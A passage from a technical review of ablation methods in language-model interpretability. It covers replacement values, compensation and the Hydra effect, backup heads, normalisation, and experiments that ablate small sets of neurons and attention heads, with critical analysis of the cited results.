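A common objection to ablation is that it forces the network to run on combinations of activations that never occurred in training. The measured damage may then reflect the network's response to these unfamiliar combinations rather than the unit's normal contribution.

Li and Janson reply that almost any intervention on a hidden unit creates a combination of activations that would otherwise practically never occur, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. They argue that this is harmless if later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. A combination that does occur in training can still mislead later layers if it belongs to a different input. On this view, the experimenter should worry about misleading later layers, or "spoofing", rather than about unfamiliar activations as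 such.

The reply does not remove the problem for cumulative ablation, where the effects of many replacements can build up. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits that work when everything outside them takes its values from an altered prompt. When mean values were used instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation scored zero, but a circuit for the same task in another model scored 0.92. The results are consistent with greater sensitivity to the replacement value when more connections are ablated.

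Resampling is a partial remedy, because every replacement is a value the unit produces on some input. But the replacement can carry information about the input it came from, and values that are normal separately may still conflict when combined. Counterfactual prompts reduce the conflict, but someone has to design them for each task, and some tasks have no suitable prompt pairs.

Resampling can also serve as a stricter test than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers requiring that a unit outside a circuit be replaceable by any value it took on the pretraining data. In early results, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. A circuit that passes under mean ablation may therefore still depend on the excluded units staying close to their averages.

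Fitted constants reduce spoofing, but they must be refitted whenever the ablated set changes, because the best value for one unit depends on which others are ablated. A full ablation curve for 1,000 units could need 1,000 separate fits. The constants also depend on the dataset and the loss, so a value that is harmless on one task may be misleading on another.

### Do rankings survive a change of value?

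Researchers can also repeat an experiment with several replacement values, and some findings hold up well. When Bair and colleagues ablated five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the variation between their runs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to add the extra one. Ablating a set of heads made the model go back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value matched to each prompt.

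These tests show that ablating a chosen set still does damage when the replacement value changes, but not that each replacement method would have chosen the same set. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares how the methods rank 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on a test of factual recall. The neurons of the first layer ranked first whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values from other prompts, although the size of the effect varied.

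Similar results from zero and mean ablation may also mean very little, because the units' average activations may already be close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much ablating units selected for different grammatical tasks reduced accuracy on those tasks. In five of seven language models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988. The average activations in those models were very close to zero, so the two methods replaced activations with nearly the same values. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

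Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that rankings can change, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They swapped some parts of published circuits for others to make many rival circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's under a given replacement method. They then measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, always using resampling, and counted the pairs in which the better-scoring circuit did worse.

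| Pairs compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Indirect object identification, published circuit and an altered one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |

Zero ablation was by far the least reliable method in one case and slightly the most reliable in the other, so a method that works on one task may fail on another. The final test uses resampling, which gives resampling an advantage, so the 53.4% shows that the two methods disagree about these circuits but does not prove that zero ablation is wrong. Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 pairs where the misranking persisted, and the preference reversed in 96. This supports their explanation that the replacement values had distorted the circuit's inputs.

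If different replacement values produce different rankings of units, reporting them all exposes the disagreement but does not show which ranking to trust. Even matching rankings may share an error in how the experimenter carried out the ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes one such error in zero ablation. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs in a final step, so zeroing part of the result after that step removes a little of every head instead of all of one. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

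## How networks compensate for ablated parts

Ablating one part of a network changes the input to every later layer. In language models, the later layers often make up for some of the loss, which researchers call compensation or self-repair. This happens within a single run, with no change to the weights, and it can make a part that contributes a lot look almost irrelevant.

### Direct and total effect

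A language model scores every possible next token. Apart from a final rescaling, each score is a sum of contributions from the model's layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this to separate two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is the part's own contribution, meaning the change in the score from ablating the part while holding every other part at its output from the intact run. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later layers can respond to the ablation.

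Suppose a part contributes 4 to the right answer's score of 10. When it is ablated, later parts add 3 more than before, so the score falls only to 9. The direct effect is 4, the compensation is 3 and the total effect is 1, though two quite different networks could produce these numbers.

| Contribution to the score | Network with a backup: intact | After ablation | Network with a suppressor: intact | After ablation |
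|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated part | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Later part | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Score | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

When one part of a network is ablated, a backup part takes over some of its work. A suppressor part, which had been cancelling most of the ablated part's contribution, now has nothing to cancel. McGrath and colleagues call this cancelling "erasure".

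In both networks, ablation correctly shows that the score falls by 1 without the part, but this drop doesn't necessarily equal what the part contributed in the intact network. With a backup, the drop understates the part's role by three-quarters. With a suppressor, it is a fair measure of the part's net contribution, because the part's output also triggers the suppression.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer or block of neurons at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the score of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

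"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the layer's direct effect on the output suggested. The damage should have been at least that large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers almost unchanged, but the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's score, lowered it less.

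Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer with a direct effect of 4 would have a total effect of only 1.2. When the researchers ablated earlier layers, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but when they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from neurons suppressing the answer less than before.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

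In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that attention heads in GPT-2 small can compensate for one another. They were studying how the model does indirect object identification, in which it has to choose the right one of two names. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three together, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%.

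"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) reports that after the name mover heads in GPT-2 small were ablated, eight other heads supplied the correct name. The paper calls these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy the wrong name. The term "backup" therefore describes what these heads do after the ablation, not a role they share in the intact model.

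Wang and colleagues guessed that networks compensate because of dropout, which trains them to cope with missing units. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as a general explanation, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. They suggested that training might occasionally break parts of a network on its own, which would favor robust networks, but they called this conjecture.

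Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, discuss another possibility, that several heads can do the same task and the earliest one to do it also signals to later heads that it is done. Some heads contribute less when an experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input, which fits this idea. But induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, do not seem to have backups, so the explanation can't cover every head.

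### The part played by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also studied single heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers or narrow tasks. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data. For many heads, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even in the last layer, which has no later heads or neurons to compensate.

The cause there is normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by S, a measure of the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, then

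change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. Normalisation offsets 0.19 of the loss, although no other part of the network behaves differently.

Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, on the tokens where heads had their largest direct effects. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to about 30% of the compensation, which is a different quantity. For a head with a direct effect of 4 and compensation of 3, 30% of the direct effect is 1.2 and 30% of the compensation is 0.9. They treat the number as a rough guide.

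The rest of the compensation comes from later heads and neurons, often largely from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head restored at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often act as suppressors, and different ones respond on different prompts. The total compensation also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the effect lost, so ablating a head that supported the right answer raised that answer's score.

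The choice of replacement value also affects compensation, because zero ablation tends to shrink the residual stream more than other replacements do. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation.

### Measurements in newer models

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured compensation in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge statements true or false, and in each model a single neuron or pair of neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

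The researchers varied the signal from these main neurons in steps, using a strength λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has the value it takes on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At λ = 0, it is halfway between and carries no information about the verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and weighted combinations of units contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

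E(λ) = a + γλ

Lines fitted to the later units' contributions at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal disappears, because its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 slopes, 68 were reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative, meaning the later unit contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model.

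The straight lines are stronger evidence for a gradual response than for opposition. In the table of two networks, the later part has a slope of −3 both as a backup (from 2 to 5) and as a suppressor (from −3 to 0). Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the part's contribution in the intact network. Some of the measured neurons were clearly suppressors, such as one in Gemma that lowered the margin by 2.1 before any intervention. But the researchers chose all 81 neurons because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. They also tested these four models on only one task. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

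Their scale shows why the amount of compensation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero on a true statement corresponds to λ = −4, which pushes towards "false" much more strongly than any real statement does. On a false statement, zero corresponds to λ = +4, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it.

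Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in the 2024 study. The results are compatible because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

### Finding backups by ablating more units

Ablating one unit at a time can miss both a part and its backup, just as it misses duplicates. An experimenter has to remove the part and its backup together to find that the network relies on them.

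In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small. The margin between the names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response was protecting the answer.

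To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured how much a head's effect grows once a chosen set S is gone. In the notation for performance, the growth for unit i is

[v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i}))] − [v(N) − v(N∖{i})]

In the three-unit network, removing unit 1 raises the effect of ablating its duplicate, unit 2, from 0 to 40 points. The effect of ablating unit 3 stays at 0. (Gong and colleagues measure the size of the change in the model's output instead of accuracy, but the comparison is the same.)

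They tested how often each score ranked a known backup above another head, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Backup ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Single-head ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score from the damaged model alone | 0.767 |
| Growth from the intact to the damaged model | 0.941 |

Scores from the damaged model alone are worse at identifying backup heads because they also pick out heads that mattered before the damage. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed.

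The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The growth score agreed with directly measured compensation in eleven of twelve other tests, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.123. The experimenter also has to supply the set S.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M and tracks how the network compensates. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly and the suppression of copied tokens weakened. By the tenth head, almost no suppression remained, so reducing it further could offset little of any additional loss. An ablation curve can therefore start shallow and become steeper as compensation runs out.

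### Fixed and recomputed orders

Compensation can make an ablation order outdated by changing how much the remaining units matter. Suppose a primary unit contributes 4 to a score of 10, and its backup contributes nothing until the primary is ablated, after which it contributes 3. Units C and D always contribute 0.8 and 0.5, and the rest of the network contributes 4.7. In the intact network, ablating the primary lowers the score by 1, ablating C lowers it by 0.8, ablating D lowers it by 0.5, and ablating the backup has no effect. A fixed order, with the largest drop first, therefore leaves the backup until last. An order recomputed after each ablation puts it second.

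| Units ablated | Fixed order | Score | Recomputed order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | None | 10 |
| 1 | Primary | 9 | Primary | 9 |
| 2 | C | 8.2 | Backup | 6 |
| 3 | D | 7.7 | C | 5.2 |
| 4 | Backup | 4.7 | D | 4.7 |

Bair and colleagues ran a short version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. When they chose each of five heads after removing the previous ones, maths accuracy fell by 7.5 points more than when they removed the top five from a fixed single-head ranking. Gong and colleagues rescored the heads only once, after removing a whole set, so they showed that rankings change but did not compare two full curves.

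Ranking all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 10,440 ablations if the ranking is recomputed after each removal, compared with fewer than 300 for a fixed ranking and its curve. Recomputing can also fail when one unit compensates perfectly for another. If removing either of two duplicate units alone has no effect, a search that looks only one step ahead may ablate every less important unit before it finds the pair.

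Choosing which heads to remove one at a time can expose gaps in a circuit explanation that other choices miss. Wang and colleagues tested their explanation of GPT-2 small by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the two. The circuit and the model behaved similarly when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. When they chose heads one at a time to widen the difference between the two, that difference reached 87% of the intact model's margin.

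Ablating parts in a fixed order tests a ranking of the intact network's parts, while recomputing the order after each ablation is a search for the quickest way to disable the network. McGrath and colleagues warn that choosing parts by their total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer. Recomputing does not solve this, because a backup near the top of a recomputed order may do almost nothing until another part is ablated.

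### Recovery by retraining

A network that compensates within a run uses only the weights it already has. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes those weights, so the network can recover from damage it could not compensate for before.

In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) randomly removed 25–50% of the filters from deep convolutional networks, then fine-tuned the networks. They performed as well as networks pruned by the best selection methods of the time. The researchers attributed this to the networks' plasticity, their ability to adapt during further training, rather than to the choice of filters. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) extends the comparison to 75% of filters and reports that random pruning was not much worse than the best methods, but it describes the recovery as limited to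 "a certain level".

A trained network may need certain filters at its current weights even if the same architecture can learn to do without them. Inception-v3 needed the filters that Ghorbani and Zou removed at random, while VGG-19 learned to do without its removed filters when Meyes and colleagues retrained it. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a ranking found the filters the original network relied on, especially when removing randomly chosen filters leaves accuracy just as high.

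### Many units, one direction

A unit can also look unimportant because many others carry the same signal at the same time. Suppose 100 units each add 0.02 to a layer's output along one direction. Ablating one of them reduces the signal from 2 to 1.98. Removing the direction itself takes away all of it:

y′ = y − (y · d)d

Here y is the layer's output and d is the direction, scaled to length 1.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared ablating single units with removing directions from a layer's output in a 125-million-parameter language model. Some of the model's units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Ablating it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing the corresponding direction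 from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin attributes the difference to redundancy and argues that experimenters should ablate directions instead of units. Redundancy differs from the Hydra effect because the other units were already contributing before the ablation. The experiment does not measure whether later layers also compensated.

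The result comes from a few selected units in one small, specially designed model, trained from a single random start. Oskin gives the damage from removing directions only as a ratio, without the loss itself. A random direction in a layer with 768 dimensions usually carries very little of the signal, so removing it may do so little damage that 148 times that damage is still small. Removing a direction also removes anything else the layer encodes along it. A stricter control would remove a direction that carries as much of the layer's normal variation as the original one but is unrelated to word type.

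## Small sets of neurons and attention heads in language models

Ablating one unit of a language model often does little damage, because other units carry the same signal or later layers compensate. Ablating a well-chosen group can do far more. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare the damage from ablating small, chosen groups of units with the damage from ablating random groups. In each paper, at least one way of choosing units led to more damage than random choice. It is less clear that the chosen units serve a particular function, since ablating units that every skill needs would also damage the skill being tested. Of the four papers, only *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests this systematically, by ablating the units chosen for one task and measuring accuracy on others.

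### A few neurons that break the whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. They added random noise to the model's input, a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, and scored each neuron by the average absolute change in its output over 100 repetitions. They then set neurons to zero from the top of this ranking, one more at a time, until perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 10 is as bad as choosing evenly among ten tokens.)

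Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the sets contained 3 to 45 neurons, with a median of 5. The table gives perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
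| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model, as the abstract states. In the larger model it rose by a factor of about 2,200. The paper also claims that the larger model has over 1.1 billion neurons, but this total depends on how neurons are counted. The same method gives Llama-3.2-3B about 125 million neurons, whereas Li and Subramani, who also study that model, count at most 350,208 in any of their models. By either method, the sets are a tiny fraction of all neurons.

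Most of the critical neurons were in the down-projections of the first or last layers. The down-projection is the last step of an MLP block, the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons, and it writes the block's result to the residual stream. As a control, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in three of the largest models, averaging over ten trials, and perplexity rose only gradually. They also zeroed the ten highest-ranked neurons in earlier steps of the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, whereas zeroing the four critical neurons raised it to about 1.6 million.

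Ablating the chosen sets therefore does much more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, and the down-projection is unusually sensitive. To show that the top-ranked neurons matter more than others within the down-projection, the researchers would need to ablate random down-projection neurons in the same layers.

The damage was general rather than specific to any skill. In three of the largest models, scores on seven benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics and code, all fell to zero. Llama-3.3-70B answered every sample question with a string of backslashes. A model that can't write coherent text fails any test that requires an answer, so the seven zeros are closer to a single result than to seven independent ones.

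### Coupled neurons or very large activations

Qin and colleagues ablated every subset of the four critical neurons in two small models. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons ablated.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

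Any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model close to normal, so together they seem to act like an OR gate. The paper instead explains the sudden collapse by a tightly coupled circuit, in which each neuron depends critically on the others. Such a circuit would act like an AND gate, and losing one neuron would already cause most of the damage.

The neurons may also matter only because their activations are very large. Qin and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models produce persistent, very large activations at fixed positions, and that changing a single weight in a down-projection can severely damage a model. Their score tends to be higher for neurons with large activations, because it uses the absolute change in activation. If noise moves one neuron from 1,000 to 950 and another from 1 to 0, the first scores 50 and the second scores 1, although the second has lost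 its whole signal.

Large activations could cause the sudden collapse through normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the stream contains 4,000 values of size 1 and four of size 1,000, each written by a different neuron. Its length is about 2,001. Removing one large value makes the ordinary values 1.15 times as large after normalisation. Removing two makes them 1.4 times as large, removing three doubles them, and removing all four makes them 32 times as large. This resembles the measured pattern, even though the four neurons need not carry any information about the text.

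The size of the collapse is further evidence that zeroing these neurons pushes the model toward wrong predictions, beyond removing information. If a model lost all information about the text and gave every token equal probability, its perplexity would equal the number of tokens in its vocabulary, which is at most a few hundred thousand for these models. Perplexity rose above a million in seven of the 21 models, so those models strongly favored wrong tokens. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing.

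Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons are not just "scale outliers", because the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors but not scale outliers, since a very large activation is just as large at higher precision. Their better evidence is that zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size raised perplexity only modestly, so size alone did not identify the critical sets. However, this result depends on how they measured size. A ranking by signed values would put large negative activations last, and an average over the passage could hide a neuron whose activation is large at only one position.

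A more direct test would replace each critical neuron's output with its usual value at that position. If the model then worked normally, it would need only that constant value, not any information the neuron carries about the text. Qin and colleagues multiplied the outputs by various factors and found that zero did the most damage, but scaling can't show whether the model needs the constant or the information.

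### Units chosen for a grammatical rule

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* studies units that are supposed to serve much narrower functions. The researchers tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

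A unit in this experiment is one coordinate of the residual stream at the output of one layer. For each phenomenon, the researchers used half of the sentence pairs to find the units whose activation size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units and measured accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

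| Share of units ablated | Replacement value | Chosen units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The chosen units did more damage in every row, but the averages combine very different results from individual models. With 1% of units set to zero, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and 0.76 in DeepSeek.

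The mean-ablation check supports the main result less than it seems to. The damage from the chosen units hardly changed, but the damage from random units more than tripled, so the difference shrank by about two-thirds. The replacement value may be partly responsible. The appendix describes the mean as a single number calculated over all units in all layers, but also as the value a unit typically takes. If it is a single number, it could be far from many units' normal output, and ablating to it could disrupt the model as much as ablating to zero.

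In five of the seven models, the units' average activations are close to zero, so zero and mean ablation should do about the same damage. Nearly all of the extra damage from random units would then come from GPT-2 and Gemma, at about 14 points each on average. The same arithmetic implies that random units did roughly as much damage as the chosen ones in those two models. These are inferences from the overall averages, and mean-ablation results for each model would settle them.

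The researchers did more than Qin and colleagues to rule out the possibility that their method was just selecting unusually active units. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the selection. The sets from the two halves of the data then overlapped by about 1%, compared with 63–95% for the real phenomena, so the method does not simply select the same outliers whatever the sentences are.

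However, the random sets came from the whole model, while the chosen units may be concentrated in certain layers. When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks instead, they found units for subject–verb agreement mostly in the final layers and units for ellipsis (leaving out words the reader can supply) mostly in the first. Part of the extra damage could come from which layers the chosen units are in.

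The experiment tested each set only on its own phenomenon, so it also does not show whether the damage stays within one grammatical rule. The paper instead measures how many units the phenomena share. Sets for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15–23%, while agreement and other phenomena overlapped by 6–8%. One unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. These results suggest that ablating the units for one kind of agreement would harm other kinds too, but overlap does not measure damage, because a few shared units could cause most of the effect or none of it.

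### Attention heads ablated in five orders

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether the attention heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs. They used a puzzle that people had solved during EEG recordings, which involves continuing an abstract pattern such as AAABAAA (the answer is B). They gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters a text version that included three solved examples and four possible answers.

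They ranked each model's heads by five scores.

- The patching score estimates how much a head's average output on intact puzzles raises the probability of the right answer when copied into a scrambled puzzle.
- The concept score measures how much more alike a head's outputs are for puzzles with the same pattern, across languages, symbols and answer formats.
- The brain score compares how a head's outputs differ between patterns with how the EEG signals differ.
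- The repetition score measures how closely a head's attention fits a profile that favours repeated symbols.
- The novelty score does the same for a profile that favours a symbol that appears only once.

They then zeroed heads cumulatively in each order. For the random baseline, they shuffled all of a model's heads five times and ablated each shuffled list from the top. Like the ranked sets, the random sets are nested because each step keeps the earlier heads ablated, so points on the same random curve are not independent. If a shuffled list starts with an essential head, ablating it affects every later point on the curve. The experiment therefore has only five random samples for each number of ablated heads, however many points each curve has.

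The table shows how much more accuracy each order cost than random ablation, at the point where the average difference across models was largest.

| Ablation order | Extra loss of accuracy (points) | Share of heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty | At most 0.3 | Any share tested |

Over the first 30% of heads, ablating heads in patching or concept order did more damage than ablating them in random order in all 17 models, and ablating them in brain order did so in 15. Novelty order did less damage than random order for most of the curve, and accuracy was 14 points higher than with random order after 30% of heads were ablated. Brain and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017.

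In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating 125 of the 5,120 heads in the patching order lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options. Ablating 800 heads lowered it to zero. An answer counted as correct only if the right word was the model's first choice from its whole vocabulary. A model that had lost only its ability to recognize the pattern could still score about 25% by picking an option at random, so the fall to zero probably reflects wider damage. Pinier and colleagues also recorded which of the four options the model preferred, and accuracy on that measure would help distinguish the loss of this ability from wider damage.

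### A layer-matched test that reverses the order

The nested random orders matched the number of heads but not their layers. Pinier and colleagues did match layers in a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, which they designed to find out whether repetition heads supply the information about patterns that concept heads carry. That test is also relevant to their main comparison. Accuracy before ablation was 70.5%.

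| Heads ablated | Number | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest repetition scores | 130 | 5.5 |
| Novelty heads from about the same layers | 130 | 15 |
| Random heads with neither profile, in the same layer proportions | 25 | 3.8 (mean of five sets) |

With layers roughly matched, removing novelty heads did almost three times as much damage as removing repetition heads. The main result was the reverse: removing repetition heads did more damage than removing random heads, and removing novelty heads did less. This reversal suggests that removing heads in novelty order seemed harmless partly because that order takes heads from less sensitive layers.

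The repetition heads also look less important in this test. The researchers chose the size of the random sets so that ablating one would lower the probability of the right answer about as much as ablating the 130 repetition heads, and 25 heads were enough. On average, ablating a repetition head therefore did less damage than ablating another head in those layers. The repetition heads' larger effect in the main experiment may come from the layers they are in.

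This was a single test on one model, and the layer matching was imperfect. The researchers had to take 103 of the 130 novelty heads from a nearby layer, typically three layers away, and the damage from the random sets ranged from 0 to 8.5 points. The result still makes the comparison between novelty and repetition heads uncertain in the other 16 models. The patching order has a much larger lead over random ablation, so depth is less likely to explain all of it, but that order had no layer-matched control either.

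Ablating the repetition heads lowered the model's accuracy, but a simple classifier could still read the pattern from later concept heads on every puzzle.

To see whether novelty heads matter for other tasks, Pinier and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight, including retrieval, ordinary prose and identifying what a pronoun refers to. On seven tasks, ablating novelty heads did less damage than the median result from ablating heads in random order. On prose, the damage was within the random range. They also used a patching score calculated separately for each task to find heads whose ablation damaged performance on it. Whether those heads are specific to the task depends on how much ablating them harms the other seven.

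### One task's circuit and another task's accuracy

Li and Subramani made this comparison for circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They zeroed the units in each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

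They built one kind of circuit from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from single neurons. They used two attribution methods, relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

They measured necessity as

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

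The control is a random set of the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit. The average necessity of circuits made of heads and blocks was 0.56 with integrated gradients and 0.11 with relevance patching. If the intact model scores 100% and ablating the control lowers accuracy to 80%, a necessity of 0.56 means that ablating the circuit lowers it to 24%.

To measure specificity, they kept the task fixed and varied which circuit they ablated. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five circuits. Keeping the task fixed guards against an error that comes from comparing tasks. In the invented example below, addition is fragile and the name task is robust.

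| Circuit ablated | Fall on addition (points) | Fall on the name task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 80 | 10 |
| Name task | 80 | 10 |

In the first column, ablating the other circuit harms addition as much as ablating the addition circuit does, so the gap is zero. The addition circuit looks specific to addition if you compare only the results in the first row.

| Measure | Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
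|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's units that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The first row measures consistency. Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent from example to example, but not specific to their task. With integrated gradients, ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much harm, on average, as ablating the task's own. The gap was still only 1.6 points with mean ablation, so setting activations to zero does not explain the result.

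With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined units. For the same task, the circuits found by the two attribution methods shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Li and Subramani then ablated only the units in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For five of the six tasks, ablating these units harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

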